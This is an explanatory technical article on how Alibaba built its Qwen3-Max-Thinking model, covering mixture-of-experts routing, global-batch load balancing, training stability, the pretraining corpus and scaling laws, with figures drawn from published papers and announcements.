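# How Alibaba built Qwen3-Max-Thinking: a trillion parameters, 36 trillion tokens and large-scale reinforcement learning

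## What Alibaba said about how it built the model

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a large language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released on 26 January 2026. It belongs to the Qwen family of models, which Alibaba has been releasing since 2023, and is designed to solve problems that take many steps, such as competition mathematics, scientific questions and programming. The model has over one trillion parameters. Alibaba trained the underlying model on 36 trillion tokens of text, then used what it calls substantial computing resources for reinforcement learning. The company has not published a technical report on the model, so public information about how it was built comes from a few blog posts, a news article, product documentation and Alibaba's statements to reporters.

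### The basic terms

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The model turns text into numbers, combines them with its parameters through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every possible next token. At two bytes each, a common format, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, far more than the memory of one AI chip. Qwen3-Max is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and the computation needed to run the model depends more on their number than on the total.

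A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes. *Models*, a page of Alibaba Cloud's product documentation, gives a rule of thumb that a million tokens equal about 750,000 English words, or eight to ten novels. At that rate, 36 trillion tokens would be 27 trillion words, or roughly 300 million novels, though the ratio differs for other languages and for computer code.

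Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions.

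Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token. It picks up the form of a helpful reply, or the format for calling a search engine, from the examples. Because it learns by imitation, someone has to supply good answers for it to imitate.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. The model writes its own answers, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. If the model attempts a mathematics problem sixteen times and reaches the known solution five times, the update makes those five texts more likely and the other eleven less likely. A score can come from a fixed rule, such as a comparison with a known answer or a test that runs the model's code, or from a second model that judges the text. Much of the computation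 goes into generating the attempts, because the model has to write each one in full before it can be scored.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives a final answer. Reinforcement learning encourages this because working that leads to correct answers earns high scores. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3-Max-Thinking, 79 million of the 86 million tokens the model generated were reasoning (*Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis*, 2026).

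### From preview to release

Alibaba released the model in stages over almost five months. Alibaba Cloud's release log, *Model lifecycle and updates*, lists a preview of Qwen3-Max under 5 September 2025, and VentureBeat reported that the preview had more than one trillion parameters. The official version, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, followed less than three weeks later. Its snapshot (a fixed copy of a model that customers can keep using after newer versions appear) has 23 September in its name. In Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-Max: Just Scale it*, the Qwen team described the Thinking version as "still under active training" but already reported perfect scores for it on two mathematics contests.

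On 3 November 2025, Alibaba gave customers access to a preview of the thinking mode. According to ToolNavs' *Qwen releases early preview of Qwen3-Max-Thinking*, the Qwen team presented the preview as an intermediate checkpoint, a copy of the parameters from partway through training.

Song reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance*, for the Chinese news site Jiemian, that the finished version came out late on Monday, 26 January 2026. Alibaba Cloud lists it under 27 January in the log. Developers use the model through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) under the name qwen3-max-2026-01-23. According to the log entry, this snapshot combines the thinking and non-thinking modes in one model, and customers turn the reasoning on with a setting. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is therefore one of two ways to run the same parameters.

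The date in the API name is four months after the September announcement. Work on the Thinking version therefore lasted at least four months, but Alibaba has not disclosed how many chips it used or for how much of that time.

Alibaba did not release the model's weights, as Artificial Analysis noted, so customers can send text to Qwen3-Max-Thinking and get text back but cannot download it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Alibaba's description of the model. A downloadable model normally comes with a configuration file that lists the number of layers, the number of experts and how many experts handle each token, and anyone can count its parameters.

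### Where each figure comes from

Both headline figures come from Alibaba's September post, in which the Qwen team says Qwen3-Max has over 1 trillion parameters and was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens of text. The team also says the model uses a mixture-of-experts design similar to that of the earlier Qwen3 models. It was trained with a global-batch load-balancing loss, a penalty that keeps the router, which chooses the experts, from overusing a few of them.

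Alibaba gives much of the other detail on training only as comparisons. Alibaba Cloud reports that pretraining used its chips' computing capacity 30 percent more efficiently than the run for Qwen2.5-Max-Base, the previous-generation model, and lost a fifth as much time to hardware failures as before. Without the older model's figures, nobody can convert these ratios into a number of chips, days or operations.

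The January post, *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond its Limits*, is vaguer about scale. In it, Alibaba Cloud credits the model's progress to "scaling up model parameters" and to "substantial computational resources for reinforcement learning", but gives no number for either and does not mention pretraining tokens. It also does not say which smaller model it is comparing against. The comparison is probably with earlier Qwen3 models such as Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, because Qwen3-Max already had over a trillion in September. The Qwen team's announcement on X, which TestingCatalog reproduced, is no more specific, citing "massive scale and advanced RL".

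Alibaba names five areas of improvement in the January post:

- factual knowledge
- complex reasoning
- instruction following, which means meeting the conditions a request sets
- alignment with human preferences, or giving the kind of answer that people favor when they compare several
- agent capabilities, the carrying out of tasks that involve several steps and outside tools

Alibaba attributes all five gains to the larger size and the reinforcement learning together. Its post contains no experiment that changed one while keeping the other fixed, so it does not show whether the gain in factual knowledge, for example, came from the bigger model or the later training. Alibaba describes the training method in only one sentence, which is about tools. It says that after initial fine-tuning for tool use, it trained the model further on diverse tasks with rule-based and model-based feedback.

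Crystal Liu also gives a number for the size, "over 1 trillion parameters", in a news article that Alibaba Cloud republished from Alizila, Alibaba's in-house news site. Liu writes that Alibaba scaled up the parameters "for reinforcement learning", whereas the blog post treats the larger size and the reinforcement learning as two separate causes. Developers normally fix the number of parameters before pretraining, and reinforcement learning then adjusts their values. Liu most likely condensed the blog post's sentence and merged its two halves, so the article is poor evidence that the model grew between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

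The figure of 36 trillion tokens reappeared in press coverage. 量子位's *那个用半成品刷爆SOTA的Qwen3超大杯推理版,现在正式上线* (2026), a launch report from the Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, says the model has over a trillion parameters in total, was pretrained on as many as 36 trillion tokens, and underwent reinforcement learning on a larger scale than before. The outlet says it "learned" these details and presents them separately from its summary of the blog post, so they may have come from a briefing or a press handout. Song attributes a slightly different figure to Alibaba, more than 36 trillion tokens.

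The extra "more than" may be loose wording, or it could reflect additional pretraining after September, which Alibaba's posts neither mention nor rule out. Alibaba published the 36 trillion figure for the base model. Applying it to the January release assumes that the release was built on the same base. The September post supports this assumption, since it introduces Qwen3-Max-Thinking as the reasoning variant of Qwen3-Max.

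| Part of the recipe | What Alibaba stated | Where | What it did not state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 1 trillion parameters | Alibaba Cloud, September 2025; Alibaba Cloud, January 2026 | Active parameters |
| Design | Mixture of experts on the Qwen3 pattern, with a global-batch load-balancing loss | Alibaba Cloud, September 2025 | Number of experts |
| Pretraining text | 36 trillion tokens | Alibaba Cloud, September 2025 | Make-up of the data |
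| Hardware | "Ultra-large-scale clusters"; efficiency relative to Qwen2.5-Max | Alibaba Cloud, September 2025 | Type and number of chips |
| Reinforcement learning | "Substantial" computing resources | Alibaba Cloud, January 2026 | Algorithm, number of steps, amount of computation |
| Tool training | Fine-tuning, then training with rule-based and model-based feedback | Alibaba Cloud, January 2026 | Number of tasks, share of the training |

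### What Alibaba disclosed later

Alibaba publishes some of these figures for other models. The names of its open mixture-of-experts models in the Qwen3 series include the number of active parameters, so the "A22B" in Qwen3-235B-A22B stands for 22 billion. Qwen3-Max has no such suffix. *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 announcement of the next generation, gives 17 billion active parameters out of 397 billion for the new model, but for Qwen3-Max-Base it repeats only that the total exceeds one trillion.

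The same announcement does contain an indirect clue. With 32,000 tokens of context (the text a model processes at once), the new model generates text 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max and 3.5 times as fast as Qwen3-235B-A22B, which implies that Qwen3-235B-A22B is about 2.5 times as fast as Qwen3-Max. With 256,000 tokens of context, the ratios are 19.0 and 7.2, which imply a difference of about 2.6 times.

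A gap of that size suggests that Qwen3-Max had more than 22 billion active parameters, but it isn't enough to work out the exact number. The Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) notes that moving data between chips and memory is the main cost of generating text. The amount of data moved depends not only on the active parameters but also on the design of the model's attention layers, which look back over the earlier text, and on how many requests the machines handle at once.

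The main subject of that August 2026 paper is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a much smaller model with 6 billion active parameters. In November Alibaba also said that its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, has 71 billion active parameters, according to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters*. Alibaba Cloud had moved qwen3-max-2026-01-23 to its list of legacy models by April 2026, and by early December the company had still not published a technical report on it.

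## How a mixture of experts reaches a trillion parameters

Qwen3-Max can have over a trillion parameters because each token uses only a few of the experts in every layer. Most language models are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part, a small neural network, then processes each token on its own. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and a router selects which of them process each token.

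### One token in one layer

A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies x by a table of trained weights, which gives one score per expert, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. Each selected expert processes x, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by its score:

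y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k highest-scoring experts

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its score. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. The layer's output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. Some designs rescale the two weights to add up to 1, which makes them 0.625 and 0.375. The layer doesn't run the other two experts for this token. The next token may go to a different pair, and the next layer has its own router and experts.

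The router and the experts train together on the same next-token loss. Any specialization emerges from that process, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) showed that this kind of layer works in large language models. The team trained models with between 4 and 4,096 experts, always using four per token, so that computation stayed roughly constant while the number of parameters grew. The largest had a perplexity 24 percent lower than models with the same computation but no experts beyond those used for each token. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 6 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The Google team's stated goal was to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, and Qwen3-Max exceeded both figures.

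### What total and active parameters cost

Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, because any expert may be needed for the next token and all of them have to be kept in memory. Active parameters determine most of the arithmetic, since each one requires about one multiplication and one addition per token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, takes up 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter but needs only about 44 billion operations per token, not counting the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. A dense model of the same size would need about 470 billion operations, because it uses all its parameters for every token.

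A very large model also needs a lot of communication between chips, because its experts sit on many different ones. Every layer has to send each token's numbers to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. If a layer uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, the average expert receives only one token in sixteen, so developers need very large batches to keep the chips busy.

The extra parameters improve the model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), mixture-of-experts models in the series performed about as well as dense ones trained on the same data, with a fifth as many active parameters.

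### The Qwen3 design

Alibaba Cloud says Qwen3-Max follows the Qwen3 design, and the best guide to that design is Qwen3-235B-A22B. That model has 94 layers with 128 experts each, and every token uses eight experts per layer.

These figures and the total and active parameter counts in the model's name let us estimate roughly how many parameters are in the experts. Every token uses one-sixteenth of the expert parameters and nearly all of the others, so if E stands for the expert parameters and O for the rest, in billions, then E + O = 235 and E/16 + O = 22. This gives about 227 billion parameters in the experts and 8 billion everywhere else. The model has 12,032 experts in total (94 × 128), so each has about 19 million parameters. Making the experts this small is a deliberate choice, known as fine-grained expert segmentation. It gives the router far more combinations to choose from than a few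 large experts would, since eight experts out of 128 can form over a trillion different sets.

The Qwen3 models have no shared experts. A shared expert processes every token regardless of the router's scores, and is meant to hold knowledge that all kinds of text require. The Qwen team had used shared experts in the previous generation, Qwen2.5-MoE, and later brought them back. Vultr, a cloud company that hosts the August 2026 model Qwen3.8, says the model has 512 experts per layer and that each token uses ten plus one shared expert.

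Alibaba has not published the corresponding numbers for Qwen3-Max, and they can't be inferred from the Qwen3 pattern. Adding experts to each layer while still using eight per token would raise the total parameter count but leave the active count almost unchanged. Making every expert larger would raise both. Other developers' designs at this scale also vary widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese competitor DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 6 of 384 experts per token plus a shared one, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026), from another Chinese developer, uses 16 of 896.

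### Keeping the experts in balance

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the favored experts get more training and improve, so the router picks them even more often. The rarely used experts take up memory but contribute little. Imbalance also slows training, because the chips holding idle experts have to wait for those holding busy ones.

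The usual remedy is to add a load-balancing loss, multiplied by a small weight, to the next-token loss. The load-balancing formula builds on a measure of how concentrated the tokens are among the experts. Let fᵢ be the fraction of a batch's tokens that the router sends to expert i, assuming for simplicity that each token goes to one expert. The sum of the squares, Σ fᵢ², equals 1 if one expert gets every token and 1/N if N experts share them equally. Multiplying by N makes the balanced value 1 for any number of experts, and the worst value N.

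Training cannot use this sum directly. The fractions come from counting choices, and a tiny change to the router's weights usually changes none of them, so the sum gives no indication of which way to adjust the weights. The solution is to replace one of the two factors with Pᵢ, the average probability that the router gives to expert i across the batch, which does change smoothly:

load-balancing loss = N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

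During an update, the program treats the fractions fᵢ as fixed. The penalty for giving probability to an expert is then proportional to how busy that expert is, so the update moves probability away from the busiest experts.

The result depends heavily on which tokens are counted. Large training runs divide each global batch, the text used for one update of the parameters, among many chips, each of which processes a micro-batch of a few passages at a time. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out that common training software calculated the loss separately for each micro-batch and averaged the results. The researchers, several of whom worked on the Qwen team, proposed a global-batch loss instead, which Alibaba says it used for Qwen3-Max.

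Suppose a layer has two experts and processes two micro-batches, one of computer code and one of prose. The router sends all the code to the first expert and all the prose to the second, giving the chosen expert a probability of 1 each time.

- Within the code batch, the first expert has f = 1 and P = 1 and the second has 0 for both, so the loss is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2. The prose batch also gives 2, and so does the average. This is the worst possible value for two experts.
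- Over the global batch, each expert has f = 0.5 and P = 0.5, so the loss is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1, the value for perfect balance.

Both experts do the same amount of work overall, yet the micro-batch version penalizes the router as heavily as if it had sent everything to one expert. To lower that penalty, the router has to split both code and prose between the two experts, which removes the specialization. Real micro-batches often resemble this example because developers often fill them with text from a single domain.

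The minimum loss is 1 whenever the probabilities match the choices, as they do here. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes a flaw: when they don't match, the loss can fall below 1 without perfect balance. For example, if 60 percent of tokens go to the first expert with a probability of 0.51, and the other 40 percent go to the second with a probability of 1, the loss is about 0.92.

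The global version takes little extra work to calculate because the chips exchange only the fractions fᵢ, one number per expert. Each chip calculates a loss from the shared fractions and its own probabilities. The average of these losses equals the loss for the whole batch because the formula is linear in Pᵢ. If there are too few chips to process the global batch at once, the program keeps a running count as it processes the micro-batches.

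### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with each version of the loss. They tested the models on held-out text and on benchmarks including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In each cell with an arrow, the first result is for micro-batch balancing and the second is for balancing over many more passages.

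| Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Passages counted together | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion / 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 3.4 billion / 0.6 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15 billion / 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
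| 43 billion / 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

Perplexity fell by 1.4 to 3 percent, a modest gain, but one that needs no extra parameters and very little computation. On the smallest model, raising the number of passages counted together from two to eight helped more than using six experts per token instead of four. The benchmark gains are noisier. One 3.4-billion-parameter model scored 28.8 on GSM8K with only 128 passages counted together and 25.4 with 512, so differences of a few points on that test mean little.

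Counting more tokens also makes the fractions less noisy, which could help regardless of specialization. To test this, Qiu and colleagues used a random sample of the global batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, compared with 8.038 for the full global batch and 8.167 for ordinary micro-batches, so the variety of the text accounts for nearly all the gain. Weakening the micro-batch loss helped much less, giving a perplexity of 8.154 at half the usual weight and 8.159 at an eighth.

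Global balancing also made the experts specialize more. Many handled over 20 percent of the tokens in mathematics, whereas with micro-batch balancing none handled more than 15 percent in mathematics or code. This specialization forms early in training, so a model gets the full benefit only if it uses global balancing from the start. A model that switched a tenth of the way through ended with a perplexity of 7.283, compared with 7.199 for one that used global balancing throughout and 7.383 for one that never did.

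Balancing over the global batch slows training somewhat. Because the experts specialize, a micro-batch of code can overload the chips that hold the code experts even when the global batch is balanced. On the 43-billion-parameter model, each training step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55, or 5.8 percent longer. Adding back a micro-batch loss at one-hundredth of the weight cut the slowdown to 2.6 percent and raised perplexity slightly, from 5.779 to 5.795. The paper's headline figure of under 3 percent applies to this combined version.

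Qwen3-Max is far outside the range of these experiments, in which the largest model was about a twentieth of its size and trained on one three-hundredth as many tokens. All three test models also had shared experts, which the Qwen3 models lack. The Qwen team used the global-batch loss to train Qwen3-235B-A22B on 36 trillion tokens. It reported substantial improvements from its combined changes to architecture and training, but did not measure the effect of the loss separately at that scale.

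Other developers have since adopted global balancing, though the evidence for it is mixed. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model uses it to encourage specialization. *EMO* (2026) reports that global balancing made training steadier and micro-batch balancing made it erratic, but the model deliberately sends all the tokens of a document to a limited group of experts, which micro-batch balancing works against. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), balancing within each passage gave a slightly better loss in short runs, though the developers still chose global balancing for its flexibility.

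### Balancing without an extra loss

A load-balancing loss changes the same weights as the next-token loss, and the two can conflict. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains that emphasizing the balancing loss more spreads tokens more evenly across experts but can make the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek therefore relies mainly on a different method, which *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) analyzes. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top k. After each training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. The biases affect only which experts the router selects, and the weights in the final sum still come from the original scores.

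Qiu and colleagues also tried this method on their smallest model. Counting tokens per micro-batch gave a perplexity of 8.521, and counting them over the global batch gave 8.080. With the load-balancing loss, the figures were 8.167 and 8.038. In this experiment, at least, the choice of batch affected perplexity more than the choice between a loss and a bias.

The developers of Trinity Large suspect that the bias method's standard updates destabilize training because the biases keep fluctuating after they should have settled. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes limiting the size of the updates and averaging them over time. Quantile balancing, a newer variant, replaces the gradual adjustment. It uses how far each token's score for an expert fell above or below the selection cutoff to set the bias at the level that would have given the expert its fair share of tokens.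 Kimi K3's developers use an approximate version, according to *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shows how to calculate it exactly.

In Neitemeier and colleagues' tests on a 7.5-billion-parameter model, the exact version worked well over the global batch. In the worst layer, the busiest expert received about 1.7 times its fair share of tokens over the global batch, but about 6.4 times its share within a micro-batch. The same local imbalance slowed Qiu and colleagues' 43-billion-parameter model. An additional correction reduced the local figure to about 4.5, but the model then predicted benchmark text slightly less well. In a longer run, a version of the correction improved local balance with no loss of accuracy. Because these results differ and Neitemeier and colleagues ran each setting only once, it is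 uncertain whether the correction reduces accuracy.

Fixing in advance which tokens go to which experts would guarantee balance, but *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) notes that this makes the experts less specialized and the model weaker. The paper treats balancing at a trillion parameters as an unsolved problem, partly because a penalty that works on average can still let a sudden surge of tokens exhaust a chip's memory. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that routing in the earliest expert layers occasionally collapsed even with a stronger balancing loss on those layers.

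### The smooth loss curve

Alibaba Cloud reports that the loss fell smoothly throughout Qwen3-Max's pretraining, with no spikes, or sudden jumps. It says the team never had to change the mix of data to steady the run or roll it back, which means returning to a saved copy of the model and repeating part of the training. Alibaba credits this stability to Qwen3's mixture-of-experts design. The statement does not cover reinforcement learning, where shifts in the choice of experts cause separate difficulties.

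DeepSeek's experience makes this plausible. While training DeepSeek-V4, its engineers ran into repeated spikes, which they traced to extreme values in the expert layers. The routing seemed to make these values worse. Rollbacks helped only until the spikes returned. The engineers eventually stabilized the run by capping the extreme values inside the experts. After a spike, they also selected experts for a while with a slightly older copy of the parameters, so that the router and the rest of the model did not change together. Routing can disrupt a run of this size, and a better router could prevent some of the damage.

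Yet other teams have had smooth runs for different reasons. Kimi K2, which also has a trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. *Kimi K2* (2025) credits the optimizer, the rule that turns each batch's errors into changes to the parameters. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one spike in the entire run and lists numerical errors in the optimizer among the main sources of instability. It also reports that experts could stop contributing even when the routing statistics looked healthy, so good balance doesn't guarantee stable training.

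The Qwen team's later tests also suggest that the expert design is only part of the explanation. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes training a 25-billion-parameter model with the structure of Qwen3.5, the generation after Qwen3-Max, at excessive learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. The loss spiked 4.3 times per 10,000 steps at twice the best rate, and 183 times at four times the best rate. Switching to another optimizer at the doubled rate cut the number to 0.2. The model's structure stayed the same in these comparisons. In a separate test at three times the best rate, adding a gate that rescales the numbers passing between layers reduced the spikes from 32 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps.

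The expert design probably contributed to Qwen3-Max's smooth loss curve, but the published evidence does not show how much. Alibaba has not disclosed the optimizer or learning rate, and a cautious learning rate could have mattered just as much. It also has not described a comparison run without the Qwen3 design. That design includes QK-Norm, which is unrelated to the experts and keeps the numbers that attention layers compare within a limited range. The Qwen team added it specifically to stabilize training. Qiu and colleagues measured how the global-batch loss affected quality and speed, not how often the loss spiked.

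## The 36 trillion tokens and the pretraining run

Alibaba has not described the text it used to pretrain Qwen3-Max. The best available guide is the corpus for the earlier Qwen3 models, which also came to about 36 trillion tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* described that corpus in May 2025, four months before Alibaba announced Qwen3-Max.

### The Qwen3 corpus

The Qwen3 corpus has twice as many tokens as the corpus for Qwen2.5, the previous generation, and covers 119 languages and dialects instead of 29. It contains code, science and mathematics, reasoning problems, books, multilingual text and synthetic text, which is written by a language model.

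*BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a "data wall" that developers hit once their collections reached trillions of tokens, beyond which information-rich text becomes very scarce. Strict filtering makes the shortage worse. One filtered web collection, cited in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026), keeps only 2.4 percent of a raw crawl of 280 trillion tokens, or just under 7 trillion.

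The Qwen team got around the shortage partly by extracting text from PDF-like files, which ordinary web scraping handles badly. It used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images as well as text, to read a large number of these files and Qwen2.5 to clean up the extracted text, which added trillions of tokens. The team also used Qwen2.5 and its specialized versions for mathematics and code to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code snippets.

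The team gives no exact figure for either source. Each trillion tokens is 2.8 percent of the corpus, so "trillions" of synthetic tokens could make up 6 percent of it or several times that. Human and synthetic text are also hard to separate, because Qwen2.5 edited the text from the PDFs.

The Qwen team labeled over 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety to decide how much of each kind of text to use. Developers usually set the mixture by source, such as the share that comes from web pages. The labels let the team select individual documents, so it could favor an instructive chemistry page over a poor one from the same website. It tuned the mixture by training many small models on different selections. This takes far less compute than experimenting on a large model, but the team had to assume that a mixture that suits a small model also suits a large one.

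### Three stages of training

The Qwen3 models went through the corpus in three stages.

| Stage | Tokens | Length of each training passage | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Over 30 trillion | 4,096 tokens | Broad mixture in 119 languages |
| Reasoning | About 5 trillion | 4,096 tokens | Higher quality, with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text |
| Long context | Hundreds of billions | 32,768 tokens | Three-quarters from texts of 16,384 to 32,768 tokens, the rest from texts of 4,096 to 16,384 |

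The general stage taught the model language and general knowledge. The reasoning stage used better text, and the team lowered the learning rate faster, so the model's final, smaller updates came from that text.

Training on long passages comes last because it takes more computation per token. An attention layer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a passage eight times as long needs about 64 times as many comparisons, or eight times as many per token. Qwen3 marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers inside the attention layers, and the base frequency controls how quickly the slower pairs turn. In this stage the team raised it from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which slows those pairs and helps the model tell distant positions apart. Two further techniques extend the usable length fourfold when the model runs, to about 131,000 tokens.

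The resulting base models were much better than their predecessors, especially at mathematics and code. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 71.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 62.8 for Qwen2.5-Plus, an older mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters. On EvalPlus, a group of programming tests, the new model scored 77.6 and the older one 61.4. On MMLU the gap was less than three points. Adding so much scientific and programming text would be expected to produce this pattern, but the team also changed the architecture and training methods, so the corpus may not explain all of the improvement.

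Qwen3-Max probably trained on much the same text as Qwen3, since the token total and the design are the same and Alibaba's announcement lists the Qwen3 report among its references. But Alibaba has not said that the corpus or the stages were the same, and the team could have replaced older synthetic text with text from newer models without changing the total. The long-context stage probably did change, because Alibaba Cloud says its engineers were able to train Qwen3-Max with a context length of 1 million tokens, about 30 times the limit in the Qwen3 recipe.

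### How much text a trillion parameters need

If the corpus was the same, Alibaba made the model more than four times as large as Qwen3-235B-A22B without training it on more text. Whether that was sensible depends on how many tokens a model needs per parameter.

In 2022, DeepMind researchers published the best-known study of how to divide a fixed training budget between a larger model and more text. They concluded that a model twice as large should train on twice as many tokens. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Chinchilla beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which used about as much computing power to train but trained on only about one token per parameter.

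The rule minimizes the cost of training and ignores the cost of using the model afterward. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, add the two together:

total computation = 6 · N · D + 2 · N · T

Using a model takes as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, that would be 108 trillion. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save money overall by training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

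A mixture of experts also complicates the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, because training compute depends on the active parameters, but the inactive ones still add capacity to learn from text. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained over 280 models, the largest with 5 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts the best model size and number of training tokens for a given compute budget. For 10²² operations, the predicted best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 88.6 billion tokens, or 4.7 tokens per parameter. With 32 experts, of which each token uses one, the best model has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 136.9 billion tokens, or 11.2 per active parameter. Even the dense model's ratio is far below 20, so the best ratio depends heavily on the training setup and the text.

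Other studies reached similar conclusions. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate. Their formulas give an optimum of about 36 billion tokens for a dense model and 58 billion for a mixture of experts at 3 × 10²⁰ operations, the largest budget used to fit them. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that as the share of inactive experts rises, the best model for a fixed budget has more total parameters and fewer active ones, which leaves computation for more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same shift in parameters at five budgets. According to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), developers should still increase text and active parameters together as budgets grow.

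Large models now train on far more text than Chinchilla did, whichever parameters one counts:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 153 | 1,636 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,308 |
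| Qwen3-Max | Over 1 trillion | Not disclosed | 36 trillion | Under 36 | Unknown |

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* gives the figures for Trinity Large. Qwen3-Max would have been trained on 720 tokens per active parameter if it had 50 billion active parameters, or 360 if it had 100 billion. Either ratio would be very high compared with those in the scaling studies, though those studies used much smaller models.

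By these measures Qwen3-235B-A22B had an unusually large amount of text for its size, so there was room to enlarge the model without starving it. Kimi K2, another trillion-parameter model, trained on less than half as many tokens as Qwen3-Max. But enlarging a model on a fixed body of text has diminishing returns. In its simplest form, the formula that most scaling studies start from is:

loss = a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ + e

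Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. The constant e is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Enlarging the model shrinks only the first term, and the developer has to add text to shrink the second. If Alibaba reused the corpus, all of the improvement in Qwen3-Max's pretraining loss had to come from the larger size or better training methods.

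Lower loss may also not help every task equally. When Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, those with a larger share of inactive experts did worse at reading comprehension. They suspect this is because these models do less computation per token. They also found that writing out the reasoning before answering helped mixtures of experts more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. That would favor a thinking mode, although their models were much smaller than Qwen3-Max.

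### When the same text comes around again

The model processed 36 trillion tokens, some of which may be repeats. Developers often train on scarce, valuable text several times. GPT-3's training, for example, went through its Wikipedia data 3.4 times but covered only part of its web crawl. The Qwen team has not disclosed whether it repeated any text, for example by using it in both the general and the reasoning stages.

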